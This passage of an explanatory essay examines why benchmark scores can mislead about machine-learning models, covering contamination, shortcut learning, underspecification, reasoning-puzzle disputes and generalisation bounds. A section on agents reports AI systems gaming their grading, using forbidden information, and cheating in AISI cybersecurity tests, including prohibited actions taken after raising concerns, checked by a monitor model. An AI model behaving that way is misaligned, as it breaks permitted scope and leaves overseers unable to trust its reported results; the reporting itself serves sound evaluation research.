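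The choice of comparison matters more. The human figure includes adjustments for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report and for the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive. An independent study supports the overall result. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police. But the results for individual cities are less stable. The institute found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so both can be right, but neither percentage is a fixed property of the software.

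The human benchmarks in Waymo's analysis also leave out freeways, where the company began carrying passengers in California in November 2025. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and fixes, but the cars still entered closures afterward.

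The freeway ban is compatible with the 82% figure. According to the company, the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would not have included them. A record of crashes on city streets also gives little information about how a car will respond to a closed freeway lane.

The cars also change. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the 275-million-mile calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier. The fleet added about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026. At that pace, it would need more than 16 months to cover 275 million miles on a single version of the software.

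### How tests wear out

A test set also loses value as developers use it. If they decide on 1,000 models beforehand and test them all, one of them may score well by luck. To keep every score within one point of the truth at 95% confidence, they need

n = ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²),

or about 53,000 examples instead of 18,400. That is a modest price for a thousand models. The trouble starts when developers look at the scores and use them to decide what to try next, because later models then depend on the test set and the calculation no longer applies.

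An extreme case shows how much scores can reveal about a test's answers. If someone fills in 2,500 answer sheets at random for a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, they can submit each sheet and reverse all the answers on any that score below half. They can then combine the sheets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will get about 65% on this test but 50% on any other, since it contains no knowledge of the subject.

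Image recognition researchers had reason to fear a milder version of this, because they had competed on the same pictures for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) checked by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to confirm the labels using nearly the same instructions. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the original source, and two graduate students on the team replaced the original student labellers.

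Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for at most about one point either way. (This margin comes from an exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers, which needs fewer examples than Hoeffding's inequality.) Recht and colleagues split the change in error into parts:

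old test error − new test error = (old test error − error on the old distribution) + (error on the old distribution − error on the new distribution) + (error on the new distribution − new test error).

The opening bracket measures how far reuse had flattered the models, the middle one measures any difference between the two sources of pictures, and the last is sampling error. Nobody can separate reuse from a difference in the pictures by looking at one model. But if reuse were to blame, later models, which had gone through more rounds of tuning, should have lost more of their advantage. The opposite happened. On ImageNet, the results lay close to the line

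new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so a model that led by 10 points on the old test led by about 11 on the new one. The ranking barely changed.

The main cause therefore seems to have been a small difference in the pictures. The team made three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how readily workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one version and 2.1 points higher for another. The choice of version changed accuracy about as much as several years of progress had.

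This evidence rules out the most serious concern about reusing a test set, though not the possibility that reuse caused an equal drop in every model's score. It gives less support to the assumption that test data and the data a model meets in use share a distribution. A team that tried to reproduce a distribution using the original instructions couldn't match it closely enough to keep the scores the same.

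Language models add another way for a test to fail. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the web, which may include published test questions with their answers. This is known as contamination, and it can happen without anyone looking at a score. If a model has memorised a fraction c of the questions and has accuracy a on the rest, its expected score is

c + (1 − c)a.

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised a fifth of the test will score about 68%. Adding more questions from the same source narrows the margin of error around that inflated score but doesn't correct it.

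Reusing the ImageNet test did no damage, but that finding doesn't carry over to contamination. One possible reason, according to Recht and colleagues, is that researchers trained their models in similar ways on a fixed set of pictures, which limited how closely any model could fit the test. But with contamination, the test questions are in the training data.

Contamination is easy to avoid for addition, because there are so many pairs of ten-digit numbers that a randomly drawn pair will almost certainly be new to the model. For most subjects, someone has to write fresh questions. A lower score on these may mean that the model had memorised the old ones or that the new ones are harder, as the new photographs were. If models trained before the old questions appeared also do worse on the fresh ones, difficulty is the more likely cause.

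### A clean score on the wrong question

Even an uncontaminated test may measure something other than what people take it to measure. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on ID photographs of more than 1,850 people, some of whom were convicted criminals or wanted by the police, and reported that it could tell the criminals from the rest. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) uses their work as a warning. The network had a 0.954 probability of ranking a randomly chosen criminal's photograph above a randomly chosen non-criminal's, a standard measure of performance. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had not simply memorised noise.

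The result is good evidence that the two sets of photographs differed in some way the network could detect, but it is no evidence for Wu and Zhang's conclusion that faces reveal criminality. The network may have used a shortcut, a rule that works on the available data but is not the one the task calls for. A shortcut would also work on held-out photographs from the same two sets.

Exams for language models raise a similar problem. A law student who passes the bar exam can usually also read a contract and notice what is missing, so passing is evidence of a wider ability. But the evidence for that link comes from people. A model may have the knowledge to pass without the other skills, so researchers have to test those skills directly.

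### Is a good record enough?

Medicine offers the best case for relying on results without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without a settled explanation of its effect. Trusting explanations over trials has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials refuted the theory. If an opaque network detects a disease more accurately than the alternatives, requiring a model that people can understand means missing cases. Regulators could approve a network as they approve a drug, for specific uses in which trials have confirmed its accuracy.

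Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a general theory of this kind, computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for trust* (2019). It holds that people are justified in believing a program's results if the program is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they don't know how it works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical AI and argue that explanations don't remove the need for trust. The usual tools for explaining a network are also programs, so a doctor who sees a heat map of the important parts of a scan has to trust that the map is right. This is a good objection to explanations that nobody has checked. But if an explanation correctly predicts what a network will do on new inputs, we can trust it on the same grounds as the network.

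Computational reliabilism also requires more than a record of success. It uses four signs of reliability: a history of successful use, checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results survive changes in a model's assumptions, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Jongsma add another, some insight into how the program works. Durán writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases. One of his examples is the microscope, which people trust partly because its makers used the laws of optics to build it. Those laws are a principled reason for trust, and few networks have anything comparable.

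Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that even a reliable model can be right by luck. Someone who checks a stopped clock at the right moment gets the correct time, but would have been wrong a minute later. Similarly, a model that rarely diagnoses a disease found in 2% of patients will be right about 98% of the time, though its answers may have nothing to do with who is ill. Vandenburgh wants a model's answers to be safe, meaning they could not easily have been wrong, so the model must stay accurate when circumstances change a little.

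As long as conditions stay the same, a reliabilist can fairly reply that dependence on the wrong features matters only if it lowers accuracy in practice. But *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that models often do very well in training and then fail in the real world, sometimes because the data distribution has changed over time. A track record can show such a change only after the errors have begun.

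The comparison with drugs is limited here, because doctors who don't know how a drug works still know a good deal about when a trial's results may not apply, for example to children, pregnant women or people with failing kidneys. The molecule also stays the same from year to year. With a diagnostic network, people may not know beforehand whether a new scanner or a different mix of patients will affect its reliability. Durán and Jongsma themselves point out that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the record therefore has to gather its own record, or find a reason to think the difference won't matter.

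## Right answers from the wrong rule

A network can lose accuracy at a new hospital even if its original test was large, fair and free of contamination. This often happens because the network never used the rule people had in mind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. As an example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location.

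Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Held-out pictures from the same source can't distinguish these rules, because they all give the right answer on those pictures. Distinguishing them requires a picture on which they give different answers, such as a star in a moon's corner.

Photographs can mislead networks in the same way. Most pictures of cows also show grass, and networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because cows spend most of their time on grass.

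### A pneumonia detector that could recognise hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, then tested it on other patients from the same two places. Given one random X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the network scored the one with pneumonia higher 93.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

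On Mount Sinai's patients alone, the same network scored 80.5%, and on NIH's alone 73.3%. It did better on the mixture because the hospital itself was a clue. From the published figures, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the other X-rays. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, guessing when both come from the same place. Its score is

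0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured 86.1% for such a program. They also trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. It used a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, but most small patches of an image were enough alone to identify the hospital.

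To find out whether this clue changes what a network learns, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place. Overall, 5% of the patients always had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were split. With 5% at both places, the network scored 73.9% on new patients from the training hospitals and 73.2% in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 89.9% and 64.1%. The stronger clue added 16 points to the test score without making the network any better in Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to tell whether it became worse there.)

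DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Developers of COVID-19 detectors had taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. Networks trained this way lost half their performance at new hospitals. Part of the remaining performance came from differences in patient positioning that recurred at the new hospitals, rather than from signs of disease. A test at a second hospital can therefore miss a shortcut that works at both.

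### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the pneumonia study, training favoured the hospital clue because using it raised the score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which several rules score equally well and training settles on one more or less by accident.

One of their examples is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people, I, follows

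dI/dt = (β − 1/D) I.

Early case counts determine the growth rate, β − 1/D, but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the full model peaks with 30% of the population infected for the first pair and about 5% for the second.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A network's ordinary score was not useful for predicting its score on the pixelated pictures.

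The researchers found a similar pattern in ten networks that detect eye disease in diabetics. The networks performed alike on the types of camera used in training but differed from one another on a new type. The test on the new camera used 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check indicated that the smaller sample did not explain the difference.

If the training data had forced every network to learn the same shortcut, they would all have failed in the same way. Because they failed in different ways, a developer could train several and keep the one that does best under stress, possibly without lowering its ordinary score. The developer would have to know which stresses to test.

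### Tests that tell rules apart

Psychologists had the same difficulty with animals. Rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats can barely see colour. They were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. Tests of learned solutions follow the same logic:

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What a failure suggests |
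|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | One feature of the input | The rest of the input | The model uses a feature it should ignore, or ignores one it should use |
| Renamed or renumbered problem | Names, numbers or wording | The method of solution | The model remembers the problem or depends on its wording |
| Longer input | The length | The rule | The learned procedure works only up to some size |
| Detour | One step that the model chose | The goal and the rules for legal steps | The model has learned usual sequences without what connects them |

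Minimal edits have shown that larger models still use shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 175 multiple-choice medical questions that clinicians agreed require an image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. Some of its success without images came from clues in the wrong options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, while its score with images rose to 90.9%.

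For another 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. This suggests the model sometimes relied on a familiar pairing of question and answer, though the researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks. Four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and often described images they had never received. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the leading models and radiologists on held-out questions. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read images. These results don't show that the leading models ignore images when they have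 them. In Gu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored almost 29 points higher with the images than without them.

Edited inputs can also help to remove a shortcut. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one condition to normal chest X-rays while leaving the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. All four existing models tested on these images changed their predictions for other conditions too. Some of this may have been legitimate, because the generator often enlarged the heart even when the prompt didn't include this change. When Cooke and colleagues trained a network on both original and edited X-rays, most of the effect disappeared, and the network improved on five of six conditions in data from other hospitals. But it now tended to underestimate other conditions whenever one was present, because it had learned from edited X-rays that had each gained only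 one condition.

Changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem tests for a different kind of shortcut. A model that has learned the method should still solve the problem, provided the new numbers are no harder to work with. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with seating puzzles. They gave language models two different sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible, and checked whether the models accepted the same further clues after each. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating, but scored 0.21 out of 1 on the consistency check.

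### Directions without a map

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They gave transformers a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", and trained them to predict the next direction. They trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million random routes.

For pairs of starting points and destinations that were not in the training data, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. Almost every turn the models predicted was legal.

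Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used a stricter check. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there. They counted a continuation as possible if the model gave each of its turns a probability above 1%. The model trained on shortest routes passed in only 10% of cases, and the one trained on random routes in 50%.

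They also reconstructed a street map from the directions produced by the model trained on random routes. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

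In the detour test, a program sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

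A navigation program with a correct map would plan a new route after each detour. The model trained on shortest routes could not do this, although its ordinary scores were almost perfect. It had also never left a shortest route in training, so every detour put it in an unfamiliar situation.

The other model's map was incoherent too, but the model still performed well when half of its turns were replaced. A third model of the same size, trained on routes that were close to the shortest, failed almost completely at a 10% chance of detours, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Training on varied routes seems to have made the second model robust without giving it an accurate map. An incoherent map is a reason to expect failures somewhere, but we can't predict from it which tests a model will fail.

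### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict the paths of the planets from geometric patterns such as ellipses. Newton later derived those patterns from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns those laws.

They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then gave it a little further training, this time to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

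F = G m M / r²,

where m is the planet's mass, M the sun's mass, r the distance between them and G a constant. They supplied 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and the model predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to find a formula that matched the model's predictions. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a single mass. When they gave a comparison model the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

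The test is harder than it sounds because a planet's path reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. The planet's acceleration is the force divided by its mass m, or GM/r², which doesn't contain m. The planets' pull on one another might have revealed their masses, but the simulation left it out. The comparison model received the masses, so it didn't have this problem. The missing information can't explain the whole failure, though, because three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance either.

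Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such models learn instead when they trained models on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Training a model to predict the next move rewards it for tracking whatever affects that move, which may not require the whole board. Similarly, a model can predict the next point on an orbit without representing the force that produces the orbit.

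The method measures what a model learns easily from a few new examples, so it could miss knowledge that the model has but doesn't use in the new task.

### Longer inputs than in training

We know the exact general rule for addition, so longer numbers are a clear test of whether a model has learned it. The transformer whose accuracy dropped when numbers grew from five digits to six had not learned a method of carrying that works in every column.

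*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, which found that digit order affects addition, also proposes a way to predict on which tasks a transformer trained on short inputs will succeed on longer ones. It uses RASP-L, a small programming language of operations that transformers can carry out easily. The paper conjectures that the transformer will tend to succeed if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training examples are varied enough to rule out simpler programs that work only on short inputs.

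To copy 7 3 9 1, for example, a transformer can find the last digit it wrote in the original sequence, then write the digit that follows it. After writing 3, it finds the 3 and writes 9. But in 7 3 9 3 1, 3 appears twice, so the lookup could lead to either 9 or 1. The conjecture therefore predicts that copying will extend to longer inputs when no symbol repeats, but will tend to fail when symbols repeat.

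Transformers should also fail at parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. Changing one digit always reverses the answer, but attention takes weighted averages, and in a string of length n the change shifts the proportion of ones by only 1/n. The difference that the transformer has to detect therefore shrinks as the string gets longer. The task becomes much easier if the transformer writes down the running answer after every digit, because each step then depends only on the previous answer and the next digit.

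Writing the digits of a sum in the usual order is difficult because the leading digit can depend on a carry from the far right. If the units are written first, each step needs only the current column and one carry. With markers to match up the digits, a short program can solve this version, which would explain why transformers did better with it.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, developed a mathematical theory for transformers that learn a separate label for each position. They proved that length generalisation is possible for a large family of tasks, which includes copying without repeated symbols but not copying with repeats, parity, or addition in its usual format. In their experiments, the theory correctly predicted success and failure across a range of tasks. The proof assumes an idealised form of training,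 so it doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will succeed. But unlike a test score, the theory gives a reason to expect success or failure on a task before anyone tries the longer inputs.

### The dispute over reasoning puzzles

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, which should help with tasks that take many small steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested this with puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.

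Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their standard versions, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the largest. The researchers took the zero scores as a sign of fundamental limits in the models' reasoning.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the scoring did not separate failures of reasoning from limits on answer length. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, the solution would need more than 300,000 tokens, far more than those models could write in one answer. The comment also points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three cannot safely carry six or more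 pairs across, so failing to solve those puzzles was not evidence of poor reasoning.

Small errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose a model has learned the rule for the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but gets one move in a thousand wrong. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so it will finish without an error only 0.999^1023 of the time, or about 36%. It will almost never complete fifteen disks. A score that falls to zero therefore doesn't show that the model has the wrong rule. To find out, researchers would need to examine the mistakes, as Vafa and colleagues did when they compared their model's map with one built from random errors.

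These objections weaken the claim about fundamental limits, but they don't show that the models reasoned well. Solution length is also a poor guide to difficulty. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple recipe, while a river crossing can have a short solution that takes a lot of search to find. The zero scores came from models available in early 2025, so they don't show where current models fail. A current agent that can run code doesn't need to write out the moves, because a short program can generate them.

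### Agents that game their grading

Agents, which are models that run code or use other tools, can also pass a test by interfering with it or by finding the answers. If training rewards an agent for passing automatic checks, the agent can earn the same reward by getting around the checks as by doing the task. This is another case of underspecification, but here the agent can look for new shortcuts while it works.

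An agent can get the right answer on a test by using information it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. For example, an agent asked to repair an old bug might look up a later version of the program, in which the developers had already fixed it. The repair would pass every check but provide no evidence that the agent can fix a new bug.

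Every leading model in cybersecurity tests run by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, cheated without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out prohibited actions after raising concerns about them in its reasoning. AISI uses another language model to look for cheating in the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

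The more often an agent cheats, the more its score can overstate how often it passes honestly. Suppose an agent passes 70% of its runs. If it cheats in 1% of all its runs, it must have passed at least 69% honestly. If it cheats in 60%, it may have passed only 10% honestly.

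## Mathematical bounds on how far a trained model can fall short on new data

A test judges a model on examples that training never used. A generalisation bound is a theorem that starts from the training examples instead. It takes the model's error on those examples, the number of examples and a measure of complexity, and limits the error on new inputs from the same distribution. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the general form as

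true error ≤ training error + ε(n, δ),

where n is the number of examples and ε is a penalty that grows with complexity and shrinks as n grows. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which allows for bad luck in the draw of training examples. If the penalty for an error rate is 1 or more, the bound is vacuous, because no error rate exceeds 100%.

If a network's complexity turns out to be low, a bound might also explain why the network succeeds, which a test score can't do.

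### Counting the possible models

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margin of error for a test, assumes that nobody used the examples to choose the model. Training breaks this assumption because it picks the model for its low error on those examples. One solution is to prove a guarantee that holds for every model that training could have produced.

Suppose a file of b bits, in a format fixed beforehand, is enough to describe the model. There are 2^b such files, so they describe at most 2^b models. For any one of these models, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

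P(true error − training error ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

The chance that at least one of the models does this badly is no more than the sum of their separate chances, 2^b × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the description-length bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) proves the same result for any finite set of models, replacing b ln 2 with the logarithm of the number of models.

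Take a model that needs a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and set δ = 0.05. With 50,000 training examples, the penalty is

√((693,147 + 3) / 100,000) ≈ 2.6,

so the bound is vacuous. With ten million examples it is about 0.19, and a model with 5% training error has a true error below about 24%. To get a penalty of 0.1 from 50,000 examples, the file would have to be no longer than about 1,440 bits, which is shorter than this paragraph.

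The format must be fixed beforehand. Otherwise, anyone could take a trained network and invent a format that stores it as the file "1". The format can still give some models shorter files than others. If no file is the beginning of another, a model with a b-bit file can receive a share 2^(−b) of the permitted failure probability δ, and the shares add up to at most δ. The penalty then depends on the length of the model's own file, even if other models need much longer ones.

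### Networks that fit random labels

Older bounds measure the complexity of everything an architecture can represent. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is the ability to fit noise. For a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it is

the average over random labels σ of the maximum over models h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ).

A value near 0 means no model in the class fits random labels well, so a good fit to real labels is unlikely to be an accident. A value of 1 means that for any set of labels, the class contains a model that fits them perfectly, so the resulting bound is useless.

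Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this ability directly. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with random ones and trained standard networks as before. These are their results for networks of the Inception family, trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

| Labels used in training | CIFAR-10, training accuracy | CIFAR-10, test accuracy | ImageNet, training accuracy | ImageNet, test accuracy |
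|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks memorised the random labels, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 could even fit labels attached to pictures of random pixels.

If a bound's penalty depends only on the architecture and the training method, the penalty is the same for true and random labels. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, training and test accuracy differ by 90 points, so the penalty must be at least 0.90 for the bound to hold. The penalty is then at least 0.90 for the true labels too, where the difference was only 14 points. This argument applies to Rademacher complexity and other measures of what an architecture can represent. It also applies to uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can affect the result, because the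 definition of uniform stability doesn't depend on the data's labels.

Many researchers had credited good generalisation to regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalising large weights. Zhang and colleagues found that these techniques helped but were not essential. The ImageNet network reached 77.84% test accuracy with all of them and 59.80% with none, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The techniques also did not reliably prevent memorisation, since a network trained with two of them still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels.

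*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that training can reach complicated models, not just that an architecture can represent them. If training could reach only simple models, the training error on the random labels would have stayed high, but it did not.

The description-length bound survives the experiment because two networks with the same architecture can have files of different lengths. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 pictures with ten classes. For nearly all of them, a network that reproduces every label needs a file of at least about

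50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits,

since there aren't enough shorter files to go round. The penalty is then about 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing. A network trained on true labels might need far fewer bits, but someone has to find the shorter file to show this.

### The limits of uniform convergence

The proof of the description-length bound requires training error to be close to true error for all the models at once. This requirement is called uniform convergence, and most bounds for deep networks rely on it. After the random-label experiment, theorists tried to require this only of the models that training tends to produce, often by measuring the size of the weights or how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

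Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds could get worse with more training data. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of pictures from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. According to the rates they measured, using ten times as many pictures would cut the test error to about 37% of what it was but multiply the bounds by almost five. Training on more pictures moved the weights further from their starting values, and the bounds grew with that distance. The networks were trained on small batches of examples, and the problem was less severe with larger ones.

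They then constructed cases in which no uniform convergence bound can work. In the simplest, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its label and a much larger number, D, that contain only random noise. A linear classifier takes one step of gradient descent for each of n training examples. If we count a positive score as a right answer, its typical scores are as follows:

- On a training example, the score is 4 + 32 = 36. The informative coordinates contribute 4. The other 32 appears because the weights have absorbed the example's own noise, which naturally matches itself.
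- On a new example, the score is about 4, because its noise matches nothing in the weights. If D is 1,000 times n, the noise moves the score up or down by only about 1, so the classifier is almost always right.
- On a training example with its noise reversed in sign, the score is 4 − 32 = −28, which is wrong.

The classifier therefore does almost perfectly on new data but fails on every reversed example. Noise is equally likely to point in either direction, so a whole reversed training set is as probable as the original.

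A uniform convergence guarantee can exclude a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier. Each training set produces a classifier that fails on the reversal of that set, so avoiding all these failures would mean excluding a large share of all possible datasets. Because the guarantee can exclude only a small fraction, it must cover some dataset on which a classifier with a true error near 0 has an error of 100%, which forces the penalty up to nearly 1. This holds even if the guarantee covers only the classifiers that training produces, all of which have low true error.

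Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network trained in the ordinary way to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point, although it did well on fresh random points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training examples.

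The result applies only to guarantees that training error is neither much lower nor much higher than true error. Existing techniques provide guarantees of this kind, but a purely one-sided technique might avoid this limit. The result also doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero would leave a small classifier with a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that this bound would not fully explain why the original classifier works, since it applies to a different one. Many of the useful bounds for real networks also apply to a different classifier from the one that was trained.

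### Bounds for noisy and compressed networks

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives a bound for a whole cloud of models. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses a probability distribution P over models. After training, the researcher chooses another distribution, Q, such as the trained weights with some random noise added. In the version that Bazinet and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ,

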